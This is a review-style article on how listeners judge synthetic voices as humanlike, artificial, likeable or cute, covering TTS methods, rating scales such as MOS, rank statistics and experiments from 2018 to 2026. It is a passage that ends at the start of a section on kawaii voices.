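# Humanlikeness, artificiality and the appeal of synthetic voices

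## What do listeners judge when they call a voice humanlike, artificial or charming?

A synthetic voice is computer-generated speech. Most people hear one in a navigation app, a telephone menu, a voice assistant such as Alexa or Siri, or the narration of an online video. Nearly all of these use text-to-speech (TTS) software, which turns written text into audio. Listeners tend to judge both how much such a voice sounds like a real person and how much they like it. Engineers have mostly assumed that people will like a voice more if it sounds more human. Researchers in speech technology, psychology and human-computer interaction have tested that assumption in listening experiments for more than two decades, and their results do not all agree. Some of the disagreement arises because the voices have changed a great deal, and some because researchers have asked listeners to use different words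 and scales.

### How computers make voices

In the oldest software method, programmers write rules that set the pitch, resonances and noise from moment to moment, and the program turns those settings into sound without using recordings. Nobody would mistake the result for a person, but it stays clear at very high speeds, so blind people have used it in screen readers to get through text quickly.

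Concatenative synthesis cuts recordings of a real speaker into short units, picks those that best fit the new sentence and joins them. Although every unit is human speech, *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) describes a mechanical delivery and joins that listeners can often hear. From about 2000, many systems instead used statistical models, which learn typical values of the acoustic features from recordings and generate new speech from them. Averaging the recordings in this way gets rid of the clicks at the joins, but it also removes much of the variation in a human voice. The speech sounds smooth, flat and a little muffled, an effect engineers call over-smoothing.

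Neural networks became the main way to synthesise speech after 2016, when Google's WaveNet showed that a network could learn to generate the sound wave itself. Early neural systems sometimes skipped or repeated words in long passages. Current ones produce short clips that many listeners cannot tell from a recording. A voice clone also uses a numerical summary of a particular person's voice to steer the network towards that speaker. The summary may need only a few seconds of audio, though Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, used about four minutes per speaker with the commercial service ElevenLabs. Sun and colleagues point out that models that minimise their average error still drift towards the average speaker, so a clone can sound thoroughly human but miss what distinguishes the original voice.

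A listener who called a voice "artificial" in the 1990s was probably hearing clicks or a monotone, while one who does so now may be reacting to a delivery that is slightly too even. Findings about artificial voices from one period may therefore not apply to the next.

### Pitch, resonance and melody

Fundamental frequency (F0) is the rate at which the vocal folds vibrate, and people hear it as pitch. An English speaker who turns "You're leaving" into a question usually raises F0 at the end.

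Formants are resonances of the vocal tract, the tube formed by the throat and mouth. Sliding from "ee" to "ah" on a single note keeps F0 constant but shifts the formants, because the tongue and jaw change the tube's shape. Longer tubes have lower resonances, so formants also carry information about a speaker's size, age and sex. *Voice Gender Diversity*, a research review, names F0 and formants as key components of the gender that listeners hear in a voice.

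Prosody is the melody, rhythm, stress and pausing of speech. "She fed her dog biscuits" means that the dog ate biscuits if the pause falls after "dog", and that a woman was fed dog biscuits if it falls after "her". *Toward Objective and Interpretable Prosody Evaluation in Text-to-Speech* (2025) stresses that prosody helps listeners work out a sentence's structure, which people forget when they reduce prosody to emotion. Engineers often check prosody by comparing F0 curves alone. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) criticise this in *Position* because it leaves out rhythm, stress and intensity.

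Pitch (F0) affects how human a voice sounds. In *Finding the Human Voice in AI* (2025), listeners rated human speech, clones from three systems, and speech with reduced pitch variation. They rated the ElevenLabs clones about as highly as the human speech. They gave lower ratings to the other two systems' clones and to the speech with reduced pitch variation.

### Humanlike, artificial, natural, anthropomorphic

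Humanlikeness is how much a voice sounds like a real person to the listener, and artificiality is how machine-made it sounds. Many researchers put the two at opposite ends of one scale, which assumes that every gain in one is a loss in the other. In *Kawaii Game Vocalics*, Seaborn, Nam and Rogers (2023) split such a scale into two items and had 157 people in Japan rate 18 voices of video game characters. The two ratings correlated at −.725, where −1 would mean perfect opposites. They can be treated as near-opposites in most settings, but a listener can evidently find a voice both somewhat human and somewhat artificial, as with a person speaking through heavy audio effects.

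Naturalness is a more confusing term because it has two meanings. It often means humanlikeness. *Exploring Prosodic Features Modelling for Secondary Emotions Needed for Empathetic Speech Synthesis*, for example, defines it in its instructions as "how close this voice is to the human voice". In *What is Naturalness?*, Pandey, Le Maguer and Harte (2025) argue that this covers only part of the idea and add naturalness as appropriateness, meaning that the delivery suits the situation. In this second sense, a human sports commentator would sound unnatural reading a bedtime story at full volume.

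Listeners can judge a voice's naturalness and its appropriateness differently. *Sound design for HRI* (2025) processed a humanlike voice for an animal-shaped robot until it sounded more robotic, and listeners found it less natural but nearly as appropriate. A voice that was plainly robotic from the start did badly on every measure, so the result doesn't justify using just any robotic voice. *Hot topics in speech synthesis evaluation* (Bailly, André and colleagues, 2025) goes further for the voices of non-human artefacts. These may have no human reference, so it may be more useful to ask whether the voice fits the thing that speaks.

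When researchers don't define "naturalness," listeners use their own definitions. In *How Should We Define Voice Naturalness*, Shirali-Shahreza (2023) found that participants in a typical text-to-speech test held different and sometimes contradictory definitions. Psychologists studying voice naturalness at FSU Jena, a German university, likewise see no consistent definition or terminology in the literature. To address this, *Beyond Naturalness* (2026) divides the term into ten perceptual dimensions.

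Wording matters much less when the question is plainly about human versus machine. In a pilot by Lavan and colleagues, 15 people rated how real each voice sounded and 13 others used a scale from "sounds AI-generated" to "sounds human". Everyone then made a two-way choice between the same alternatives. Average scores per clip correlated above .7 across all three measures. The pilot was small, but it suggests that researchers can compare "realness" and "humanlikeness" results with some confidence, which they cannot do with results for an undefined "naturalness".

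Anthropomorphism is treating a non-human thing as if it had human qualities, for instance by thanking a navigation app or feeling sorry for it. Some voice researchers use the word more narrowly. Seaborn and colleagues list "anthropomorphism" among their results, but the item they used is the humanlikeness rating. A driver can thank a robotic voice, and another can hear a flawless clone without attributing feelings to it, so a reader has to check the item before drawing conclusions from the label.

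Humanlike, artificial and charming are listeners' judgements, and none of them follows automatically from where the sound came from. Lavan and colleagues had 50 listeners sort 80 clips into human and AI-generated, using 40 recordings of real people and 40 generic voices invented by ElevenLabs. Listeners labelled the real people "human" 81% of the time. When another 50 listeners heard the same human recordings mixed with clones of those speakers, they labelled the real people human only 62% of the time, against 58% for the clones. With all three kinds of voice in one session, the figures were 72% for humans, 70% for clones and 39% for generic voices. Listeners therefore judged the same recordings differently depending on which other voices they heard. The researchers also removed breaths and background noise from all the clips to make them comparable, which may have made the real people sound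 less human.

Bruder, Breda and Larrouy-Maestri (2025) tested a different set of voices in *Attractive synthetic voices*. Their 75 American listeners mistook the recorded actors for AI about 14% of the time and the TTS voices for humans about 45% of the time. Bailly and colleagues object more fundamentally to using recordings as the human standard, because live speech adapts to the listener and the room and a recording does not. They consider playing back a recording to be already a form of speech synthesis.

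### Ways of asking whether people like a voice

Appeal covers several favourable judgements, each a slightly different task for the listener. Likeability is the broadest and can apply to the voice or to the imagined speaker. Pleasantness concerns the experience of listening. A 1994 recommendation from the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that sets telephone standards, explains pleasantness to listeners as how they feel about the voice and whether they enjoyed hearing it. Attractiveness is more personal, and research on human voices often links it to mate choice. It can differ from pleasantness. Bruder and colleagues cite a study in which gay men rated women's voices as pleasant but not attractive.

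Wish to interact is a judgement about future behaviour. Bruder and colleagues asked, "How much would you like to interact with this person?", which presupposes a human speaker, as they had not yet told participants that some of the voices were synthetic. Even so, average wish-to-interact and attractiveness scores for the 32 clips correlated at .96, so listeners seem to have treated the two questions as nearly the same for short clips with no real conversation to follow.

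Charm is the endearing kind of appeal. Seaborn and colleagues measure it by asking listeners how far they agree that a voice is kawaii, a Japanese concept that covers cuteness, endearment and even pity. They count a voice as kawaii when its mean rating exceeds 3.5 on the five-point scale and its median is at least 4. A voice can meet these criteria without being romantically attractive or pleasant to listen to for a two-hour audiobook.

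Researchers can also have listeners compare two voices directly instead of rating each one on a scale. Some ask for a choice between A and B. Others use the comparison format that *TTSDS2* (2025) describes, with seven steps from −3 (A is much worse) to +3 (A is much better). Listeners notice small differences more easily this way, and they don't have to decide what a "4" means. However, they may prefer a voice only because the other is more irritating. Asking which voice they would rather talk to in a given situation measures conversational preference.

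Typical wordings look like this:

| Judgement | What the listener sees | Answer | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanlikeness | "How real does this voice sound?" | 0 to 100 | Lavan and colleagues |
| Human or machine | Human or AI-generated | Choice of two | Lavan and colleagues |
| Attractiveness | "How attractive is this voice?" | 1 to 7 | Bruder and colleagues |
| Wish to interact | "How much would you like to interact with this person?" | 1 to 7 | Bruder and colleagues |
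| Charm | Agreement that the voice is kawaii | 1 to 5 | Seaborn and colleagues |
| Relative naturalness | Two clips, A and B | −3 to +3 | *TTSDS2* |

Having listeners rate these qualities separately can change the conclusion. In *The Human Takes It All*, listeners rated several qualities of synthetic voices separately. Pleasantness and trustworthiness predicted how much they liked a voice, but humanlikeness and naturalness did not.

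### The mean opinion score

Speech engineers rely mainly on the mean opinion score (MOS). Each listener rates each clip from 1 to 5, and the MOS is the average of those ratings. The format comes from a telecommunications standard for judging transmission quality. *PashtoTTS-Bench* (2026), a testing protocol for Pashto speech software, still uses the original labels of Bad, Poor, Fair, Good and Excellent.

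What a listener's rating measures depends on the instructions. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026), a technical report on a Korean AI model, defines each point on its scale. A 1 means that the audio is nearly unintelligible, a 2 that it sounds "heavily robotic", and a 5 that it is almost indistinguishable from a real human voice. The scale therefore measures intelligibility at the bottom and humanlikeness at the top. *NüshuVoice* (2026), on a TTS system for the endangered Nüshu language of China, has raters combine humanlikeness, fluency, freedom from glitches and acoustic quality in a single naturalness score. Under those instructions, a very human delivery with background hiss and a clean but robotic one could both get a 3.

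Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues (2025), in *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech*, warn reviewers that MOS tests of this kind have become saturated, with good systems scoring so near the top of the scale that the averages no longer separate them. Bailly and colleagues report the same problem in the latest Blizzard Challenge, a long-running comparison of TTS systems. Ratings of isolated sentences did not distinguish current systems from human recordings, but finer comparisons of the same sentences still revealed weaknesses.

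Cooper and colleagues also argue that researchers can't meaningfully compare MOS values from separate tests, because listeners judge each voice against the others they hear in the same test. The drop from 81% to 62% for identical human recordings shows how large this effect can be. The team warns that some papers report a "MOS" that was predicted by a program rather than given by listeners, and wants authors to label such scores as predicted.

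Their most awkward warning for anyone relating humanlikeness to appeal is that naturalness ratings may depend on how much a listener likes the speaker. If listeners rate pleasant speakers as more natural, naturalness and appeal ratings will correlate even if sounding human does nothing for a voice's appeal. A correlation alone therefore can't show which one influences the other.

### Reading the numbers

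A mean rating is hard to interpret without its scale, because 3.5 is above the midpoint on a scale from 1 to 5 but below it on a scale from 1 to 7. A mean also hides spread. If five listeners all rate one voice 3 and rate another 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5, both voices average 3, even though the listeners agree about the first and are divided over the second.

A rank correlation shows whether two ratings put voices in the same order. It runs from −1 (exactly reversed) through 0 (no relation) to +1 (identical order), and it ignores the size of the gaps, which suits rating scales, where the step from 1 to 2 may not equal the step from 4 to 5. Take five invented voices with average ratings out of 5:

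| Voice | Humanlikeness | Rank | Likeability | Rank | Rank difference | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.8 | 1 | 2.4 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| B | 2.6 | 2 | 2.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3.1 | 3 | 3.4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 4.0 | 4 | 4.2 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| E | 4.7 | 5 | 3.9 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4. With $n$ voices and no ties, Spearman's rank correlation is

$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 4}{5 \times 24} = 0.8$$

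This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes from only five voices. Their likeability ranks could fall in 120 orders, and 8 of those give a correlation of 0.8 or more, so chance alone would produce a result this strong about one time in fifteen.

Kendall's tau, the other common rank correlation, is based on comparing pairs. The five voices form ten pairs. In eight, the more humanlike voice is also better liked, and in two (A with B, D with E) the less humanlike voice is better liked. Tau is the difference between these counts divided by the total, (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6. The same data give a Spearman value of 0.8, so the lower tau does not mean the evidence is weaker. A variant called tau-b corrects for ties, which are common on five-point scales. Seaborn and colleagues report a tau-b of .356 between kawaii (cute) and humanlike ratings. Leaving ties aside, the more humanlike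 member of a pair was also the cuter one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

Published correlations are often calculated from individual ratings instead of averages per voice. *Robot Voices in Daily Life* reports Spearman correlations of .699 between humanlikeness and pleasantness and −.565 between humanlikeness and eeriness, across five voices. Its 161 degrees of freedom correspond to 163 pairs of ratings. With that many ratings, chance is an unlikely explanation for the pattern among those listeners, but the ratings are much weaker evidence that a sixth voice would follow it.

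Agreement between raters needs its own number. Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement that researchers observe with the disagreement they would expect if ratings were dealt out at random:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{expected disagreement}}$$

Identical ratings give an alpha of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. By a common rule of thumb, values up to .20 count as slight agreement, .21 to .40 as fair, .41 to .60 as moderate, .61 to .80 as substantial, and anything higher as almost perfect. Bruder and colleagues played eight clips a second time and found that listeners agreed well with their own earlier answers, with an alpha of .71 for attractiveness and .77 for wish to interact. Tastes differed between listeners, whose alpha was only .18 for attractiveness and .21 for wish to interact.

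Lavan and colleagues, by contrast, report very high agreement on realness, an intraclass correlation of .89 among 50 listeners. The contrast is mostly an artefact of the statistic. Their version, ICC(2,k), estimates how reliable the average of all $k$ raters is, and averages become stable as raters are added even when individuals differ widely. If $r$ is the agreement between single raters, the average of $k$ of them has reliability

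$$R_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

With $R_k$ at .89 and $k$ at 50, $r$ is about .14, no better than the agreement between listeners on attractiveness. The average realness rating of a clip is therefore reliable, but it predicts any one person's opinion poorly.

*PashtoTTS-Bench* recommends that researchers flag any MOS as unreliable if its agreement coefficient is below .5. That is reasonable for a quality test, where listeners are supposed to hear the same faults. For attractiveness, the rule would have flagged the ratings that Bruder and colleagues collected, even though their low alpha mostly reflects real differences in taste.

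## Do listeners like a synthetic voice more when it sounds more human?

Listeners mostly prefer synthetic voices that sound more human. In three experiments published between 2018 and 2022, listeners rated the more human-sounding voices as more likeable or pleasant, and a recording of a real person did best each time. But the synthetic voices in those experiments now sound dated, and none of the three could separate the effect of sounding human from the effect of being a better product. Newer comparisons mostly show the same pattern, but near the human end of the scale, liking seems to rise more slowly than humanlikeness.

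### Three experiments with older voices

Baird, Parada-Cabaleiro and colleagues (2018), in *The Perception and Analysis of the Likeability and Human Likeness*, played 13 male German voices to 25 listeners. One was a recording of a 30-year-old man. The other twelve came from systems dated 1974 to 2018: three rule-based synthesisers, six systems that joined units of recorded speech, and three later hybrids, two of which used neural networks. Each voice read three sentences containing items known to cause problems for German text-processing software, such as abbreviations, dates and decimal figures. Listeners rated each clip from 1 to 5 for how much they liked the voice and, in a separate task, for how human it sounded.

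*The Human Takes It All*, a study by psychologists at the University of Potsdam, compared three female voices speaking English. One was generated by IBM's Watson software, one was the voice of Hanson Robotics' humanoid robot Sophia, and one belonged to a native speaker. All three delivered the same five lines from Sophia's interviews, including a joke about taking over the world. The researchers recruited 95 adults online in 2018 and 2019 and told them the study was about first impressions of a person. Ratings were on seven-point scales, and the researchers dropped seven people with extreme ratings from the analysis.

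*Robot Voices in Daily Life* reports a laboratory experiment in Linz, Austria, in which 165 people each heard one of five female-sounding voices. The experimenters introduced each voice as that of a new service robot, which talked in German for over two minutes about the history and workings of robots. One voice was a professional speaker's, with her breaths edited out so that people would accept it as a machine's. Two were unmodified commercial voices, Amazon's Vicki and an older Microsoft voice called Hedda. The last two were altered versions of Vicki, one with a metallic effect and an echo, the other with the pitch raised until it sounded like a cartoon character.

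The table gives average ratings. "Liking" means likeability in the first two experiments and pleasantness in the third. Each synthetic row for Baird and colleagues averages all the voices of one type.

| Experiment | Voice | Humanlikeness | Liking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baird and colleagues (1 to 5) | Rule-based (3 voices) | 1.19 | 1.32 |
| | Joined units (6 voices) | 2.19 | 2.06 |
| | Hybrid (3 voices) | 3.91 | 3.36 |
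| | Human | 4.76 | 3.69 |
| *The Human Takes It All* (1 to 7) | Watson | 2.72 | 3.16 |
| | Sophia | 3.00 | 3.02 |
| | Human | 6.51 | 5.58 |
| *Robot Voices in Daily Life* (1 to 5) | Vicki, metallic | 1.52 | 2.16 |
| | Vicki, cartoon | 1.65 | 1.90 |
| | Hedda | 1.99 | 2.64 |
| | Vicki | 2.19 | 3.15 |
| | Human | 3.85 | 4.06 |

Across the 13 German voices, ranking by average humanlikeness gives almost the same order as ranking by average likeability (Spearman correlation .96). Baird and colleagues report a Pearson correlation of only .489 because they used individual ratings instead of averages. Squaring .489 gives .24, so the two sets of ratings share about a quarter of their variation. Humanlikeness therefore predicted very well which voices the group would like better on average, but predicted fairly poorly how much one listener would like one clip.

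The relation between humanlikeness and likeability is weakest among the most humanlike voices. The three hybrid voices scored 3.95, 3.91 and 3.88 for humanlikeness but ranked in the reverse order for likeability, at 3.27, 3.29 and 3.52. The differences in humanlikeness are too small to mean much, but the scores suggest that something else affects how much people like voices that sound about equally human. The real man scored about 0.85 points higher than the hybrids on humanlikeness but only 0.33 higher on likeability. That is roughly 0.4 points of likeability per point of humanlikeness, compared with about 0.75 lower down the scale. The experiment had only one human speaker, so the smaller gain may just be because people found his voice unremarkable.

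Baird and colleagues also conclude that listeners heard the three hybrids as no less human than the man. This probably goes too far. Their test was made stricter to allow for all 78 pairs of the thirteen voices, and there were only 25 listeners. If a gap of more than 0.8 on a five-point scale was not statistically significant under those conditions, it is more likely that the gap was real and the experiment was too small to confirm it.

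Only ten of the 25 listeners spoke German as their first language. Baird and colleagues did not expect this to matter, because an earlier study of theirs had found little difference between native and non-native listeners. The Potsdam data cast some doubt on that. Non-native speakers of English rated Sophia's voice 3.18 for likeability and Watson's 3.35, while native speakers rated them 2.47 and 2.52. The two groups did not differ in this way on the human voice. If non-native listeners miss some of the faults in a bad synthetic voice, they will rate it too kindly, and Baird's line should then be a little flatter than it would be with native German speakers only, so the mix of listeners probably makes the finding look weaker than it is.

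### Comparing voices and comparing listeners

The table compares different voices, but it is also possible to compare listeners of the same voice and see whether those who hear it as more human like it more. These two comparisons can give different results, and much of the apparent conflict within *The Human Takes It All* comes from confusing them.

Listeners liked the human speaker's voice more than the synthetic ones, by over two points on likeability. They found Sophia's voice slightly more human than Watson's, a statistically significant difference, but liked Watson's very slightly more, though that difference was not significant. The experiment in effect compares machine voices with a human one, so it can't show how likeability changes at levels of humanlikeness in between.

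For each synthetic voice, the researchers used multiple regression to predict how much each listener liked it from nine of the listener's ratings. This method estimates what each rating adds once the other eight are taken into account. Together, the nine ratings explained over 80% of the variation in liking, but only pleasantness and trustworthiness were significant predictors for both voices. According to the paper's abstract, a more humanlike voice was also liked more, but only for one of the two voices. The detailed results are weaker than that. For Sophia's voice, the rating that predicted liking was how human the speaker seemed, not how human the voice sounded, and the effect was barely significant.

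The regression shows that, among people who found a voice equally pleasant and trustworthy, those who thought it more human did not like it noticeably more. This doesn't prove that humanlikeness doesn't matter. "Was the voice you heard pleasant to listen to?" and "How much did you like the character's voice?" are very nearly the same question, so if a voice becomes more pleasant because it sounds more human, the regression will attribute the whole effect to pleasantness and humanlikeness will seem to add nothing.

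Eeriness gave a clearer result, and the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. They had expected more humanlike voices to seem creepier. For both synthetic voices, each extra point of humanlikeness went with about 0.65 points less eeriness, and humanlikeness accounted for about a quarter of the variation. (Three voices are too few to rule out a dip close to the human end, as the paper acknowledges.)

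Participants could also explain their ratings in their own words. They complained about odd pauses, flat or jerky melody, and emphasis that clashed with the meaning. One person compared a synthetic voice to a talking toaster. Several noticed breathing in the human clips and said it let them picture someone speaking. Others disliked a mismatch between the words and the delivery, for instance when a voice said it loved British architecture but didn't sound as if it did. These comments describe both humanlikeness and competence, since a misplaced pause makes a voice sound less like a person and also makes it harder and more annoying to listen to.

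Baird and colleagues looked for an acoustic explanation and found that the more humanlike voices varied more in fundamental frequency. The standard deviation was 9.7 Hz for a 2004 voice, 21.9 Hz for the 2018 hybrid and 24.0 Hz for the man. These figures somewhat overstate how much more the man's pitch varied, because his voice was also higher and people hear pitch in proportions. Relative to average pitch, the hybrid varied by about 20%, the man by about 17% and the 2004 voice by 10%. So the hybrid varied at least as much as the man but still sounded less human. The low ratings for speech with reduced pitch variation in *Finding the Human Voice in AI* are consistent with a link between pitch variation and humanlikeness, but that experiment measured naturalness and similarity to the original speaker, not liking.

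### "Julia" or "T380"

Besides rating the voices, participants in the Linz experiment made up a name for the robot and described what they thought it looked like. About 45% of them gave it a woman's name such as "Barbara" or "Julia", and about a third gave it a mechanical one such as "T380". The rest chose men's names, characters from fiction such as C3PO, or existing assistants such as Siri. Human names were most common for the professional speaker and for the unaltered Vicki, and least common for the cartoon version.

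Four raters then scored the descriptions of the robot's body from very mechanical to very human. Because some people left the question blank, the researchers grouped the two most realistic voices together and the other three together. The median score was 3.5 in the realistic group and 2.5 in the other. One person who heard a realistic voice imagined a pale young woman with blue eyes, and one who heard a less realistic voice imagined a round white disc.

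This is good evidence that a voice affects anthropomorphism in the wider sense, because the researchers assigned voices at random and choosing a name is a less obvious way to grade a voice than choosing a number. It is not evidence about liking, because someone can give a robot a human name and still find it irritating.

The best evidence on liking from Linz is the pleasantness ratings in the table and the eeriness ratings, which fell from 3.45 for the metallic voice to 2.41 for Vicki and 2.14 for the human speaker. Each person heard only one voice, so nobody could rate a synthetic voice lower just because it followed a human recording. This makes the result stronger than if all 163 people in the analysis had heard all five voices. Voices that sounded more human were rated more pleasant, with one exception. Of the two altered versions of Vicki, the cartoon voice sounded slightly more human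 than the metallic one but less pleasant.

### The job and the listener

The Linz researchers also asked participants how far they agreed with using the robot in six fields. On a scale from 1 to 5, averaged over all five voices, agreement was 4.07 for information and navigation, 3.46 for business and finance, 3.10 for entertainment, 2.84 for customer service, 1.98 for care and 1.68 for companionship. In all six fields, participants accepted the robot more when its voice sounded more human, with correlations ranging from .22 for information and navigation to .39 for care. In the social fields of care and companionship, they accepted the professional speaker's voice significantly more than any of the other four.

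The kind of job still affected acceptance much more than the voice did. Navigation and companionship were more than two points apart, and a humanlike voice did not come close to making up that difference. The participants also answered all six questions in a row about an imagined robot, so they may have been comparing the fields with each other. The researchers point out that the more realistic voices also sounded more female. Some of the extra acceptance in care work could come from the stereotype that women are caring, and the experiment had no male voices to check this.

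Personality mattered less than the researchers had expected. They predicted that people high in neuroticism, or with little tolerance for ambiguity, would find humanlike machine voices eerier, and found no sign of either effect. The human speaker's advantage in acceptance did grow by about a third of a point for each extra point of openness to experience, which is roughly a taste for novelty and a wide range of interests. This result is tentative, since its p-value was .046, just under the usual cut-off of .05. The analysis also compared the human recording with the other four voices together. It therefore shows that more open people were especially willing to accept a "robot" with a real woman's voice, but not that they preferred the more humanlike of two synthetic voices. Whether someone already used an assistant such as Siri or Alexa made no difference.

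*The Human Takes It All* also examines which listeners rate synthetic voices more favourably in general. Women rated Watson higher than men did on most scales and found it less eerie (3.52 against 4.26 out of 7). More agreeable people gave Sophia's voice better ratings, more neurotic people gave Watson's better ratings, and older listeners gave lower ratings on some scales. Attitudes to robots did not correlate with any rating, and interest in robots did not correlate with ratings of the synthetic voices, which surprised the researchers. They examined roughly 400 correlations and found about 45 that were significant, when chance would produce about 20. Women's higher ratings of Watson are the most consistent pattern, but a correlation between one trait and one rating could easily fail to appear in another sample.

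### Why a rising line is weaker evidence than it looks

The first problem is the small number of voices, which adding listeners does not fix. The twelve synthetic voices fall into three groups by type of system, and much of the overall rise is the step from one group to the next. Three groups can be ordered in six ways, so chance alone would put them in rising order one time in six. There is also some evidence within the groups. The two rankings correlate at .83 among the six joined-unit voices, so the rise is not only a difference between groups. But the trend is reversed among the three best voices, which are the most relevant to today's technology.

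A larger problem is that humanlikeness increased together with almost everything else. Between 1974 and 2018 synthetic voices became clearer, smoother and more accurate in reading abbreviations and numbers. A program that misreads a decimal will be rated lower for both humanlikeness and likeability, so the two ratings will move together even if nobody cares whether a voice sounds human. The comparison of altered voices in Linz has the same weakness. The metallic effect and the echo lowered Vicki's humanlikeness rating by 0.67 points and her pleasantness rating by almost a full point. The same effects would probably make a recording of a real person less pleasant too, simply because they are unpleasant.

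Most of these comparisons used one voice per system, so a result for "Watson" partly reflects the one woman's voice that the researchers picked from IBM's catalogue. *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (2026) compared six current systems, using several voices for each. The variation between voices of the same system was 82% as large as the variation between systems for humanlikeness, and 73% as large for conversational preference. Google's voices hardly differed from each other in humanlikeness, while Deepgram's differed a lot, so a result for one Deepgram voice is a poor guide to the others.

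Two voices from the same software can differ in accent. In *AI-ccent judgements* (2026), Liu, Bradshaw and Chodroff had 40 British and American listeners rate 16 ElevenLabs voices, which the listeners knew were AI-generated. Listeners rated Yorkshire voices the most trustworthy and voices with a standard southern British accent the most professional. The study did not measure liking, but *The Human Takes It All* found that trustworthiness was one of the two best predictors of liking. If the more humanlike system in an experiment happens to have a more trusted accent, the experimenter will mistake the accent's effect for an effect of humanlikeness.

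Baird and colleagues used only male voices, partly because men dominated early German text-to-speech, and the other two experiments used only female voices. Using voices of one sex keeps sex from confounding the comparisons within each experiment. But the male and female experiments also differ in nearly everything else, so we can't tell from them whether liking rises more steeply with humanlikeness for male or female voices.

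Finally, ratings from these experiments cannot be compared directly with each other, just as MOS values from separate tests cannot. Vicki, which Amazon released in 2017, scored only 30% of the way up the humanlikeness scale in Linz, while hybrids from about the same period scored 73% of the way up in the experiment by Baird and colleagues. The hybrids may have been better, but the settings probably explain part of the difference. Baird's listeners also heard a synthesiser from 1974, which would make newer voices sound more human by comparison, while the Linz participants heard a single voice after being told that it was a robot's. Even the professional speaker in Linz scored only 71% of the way up. The researchers note that this left the top of the scale unused, and suggest that the missing breaths or the robot label may have lowered her score.

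### Better controls and newer voices

Researchers can remove some of these problems by keeping the speaker the same. Cohn and Zellou (2020), in *Perception of Concatenative vs. Neural Text-To-Speech (TTS)*, compared voices built from the same speakers with the older method of joining recorded speech and with a neural network. Listeners rated the neural versions as more human-like, likeable, natural and familiar. So the rise in liking isn't only due to some speakers having nicer voices. But the two methods differ in many ways, and the experiment can't show which differences listeners were responding to.

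Ross, Corley and Lai (2024) took this further in *Is there an uncanny valley for speech?* by training all their voices on one speaker's data and then manipulating them. Pleasantness generally rose with humanlikeness, perhaps with a slight plateau. All the voices averaged below 50% for humanlikeness, so this too is evidence about the lower half of the scale.

Lavan and colleagues showed that the best voice clones now sound about as real as recordings of people, so little of the earlier difference remains for listeners to react to. But many widely used systems still sound less real, and several experiments since 2025 have tested those systems.

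The closest to a replication is *Does Speech Prosody Shape Social Perception Equally for AI and Human Voices?* (2025). Forty native Mandarin speakers rated recordings of eight people and clones of the same people's voices, made with Huawei's voice assistant. The human recordings scored higher than the clones by 1.36 standard deviations on humanlikeness, 0.84 on attractiveness and 0.70 on pleasantness. The direction is the same as in the older work, with speaker and text held constant. The gap in liking is about half as large as the gap in humanlikeness, which resembles the flattening at the top of Baird's line. The study tested only one system and two kinds of voice, so it cannot show how liking changes at intermediate levels of humanlikeness.

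In the same experiment, each speaker delivered the statements in a confident tone and in a doubtful one. Clones that listeners heard as more confident also got higher ratings for humanlikeness and for pleasantness, by nearly 0.8 points on a seven-point scale for each standard deviation of confidence. For the human recordings, the gain in humanlikeness was only about 0.3 points. A firm delivery evidently raises both ratings for a clone, so part of the link between its humanlikeness and its appeal could come from delivery. A livelier, louder and faster delivery also went with greater overall appeal in the human voices but not in the clones. The researchers think listeners treat AI voices as outsiders, as they might treat speakers with a foreign accent. This system may instead have been worse at sounding lively, and a test with several systems would help to decide between these explanations.

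*The role of prompt, voice, and personality factors* tested voices in a realistic product, recorded mindfulness exercises. Listeners found exercises with a trained AI voice more humanlike and less eerie than those with an untrained one, and they were more willing to use them. Exercises with trained voices also did no worse than ordinary ones made by people on humanlikeness, eeriness or acceptance. However, training presumably improved more than one thing about the voice, so listeners' greater willingness to use the exercises may not be due to humanlikeness.

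Not every comparison finds that people prefer a human voice. *Voice and Choice*, a paper on virtual health assistants, reviews earlier studies with mixed results. In one, Abdulrahman and Richards found no difference in likeability between a human voice and a text-to-speech voice. In others, virtual characters with synthetic voices seemed less trustworthy. The human and synthetic voices in one of these studies differed in pitch by 79%, enough to make them sound like very different speakers, so poorly matched voices may explain part of the disagreement.

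A study by the company Vocal Image, reported by IT Brief UK in 2026, covers the widest range of current systems. It compared 20 text-to-speech models from suppliers including ElevenLabs, Google and Amazon, without telling users that the speech was synthetic. It found a correlation of −.802 between listeners' detection of a voice as AI and their approval of it. The correlation is strong, and the study tested far more models than earlier experiments did. But it is a company's own result reported in the trade press, so it deserves less weight than the academic work. Vocal Image interprets the correlation as listeners rejecting a voice because they notice it is a machine. The result is just as consistent with droning or mumbling both annoying listeners and revealing that the voice is synthetic.

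*Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* had better controls, including several voices per system and recordings of actors in the same role. Asked which of two voices sounded more human, listeners picked the system over the actor 19% of the time on average. Asked which they would rather talk to, they picked the system 36% of the time. The actors won on both questions, so the general answer still holds for voices on sale in 2026, but the systems' disadvantage was considerably smaller when listeners chose whom to talk to.

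## Does sounding human make a voice cute?

Cute voices tend to sound human, but the link is only moderate, and it is probably due in large part to other traits that cute voices share, such as sounding young and feminine. Most of the evidence comes from three studies that Katie Seaborn, a human-computer interaction researcher in Tokyo, ran with different colleagues between 2023 and 2025. In all three, Japanese listeners rated how kawaii (cute) a voice sounded. In the second study, the voices of a human girl and of Pikachu, a yellow cartoon mouse, tied for cutest. In the third, the researchers raised the pitch and resonances of voices to make them cuter. This seems to have worked for some synthetic voices, but it made most of the video game characters' voices slightly less cute.

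### From baby faces to voices

Kawaii can express endearment and pity as well as cuteness. The review *Kawaii Computing* (Wang and Seaborn, 2024) describes an older sense of the word, which refers to something small and weak that a person wants to protect.

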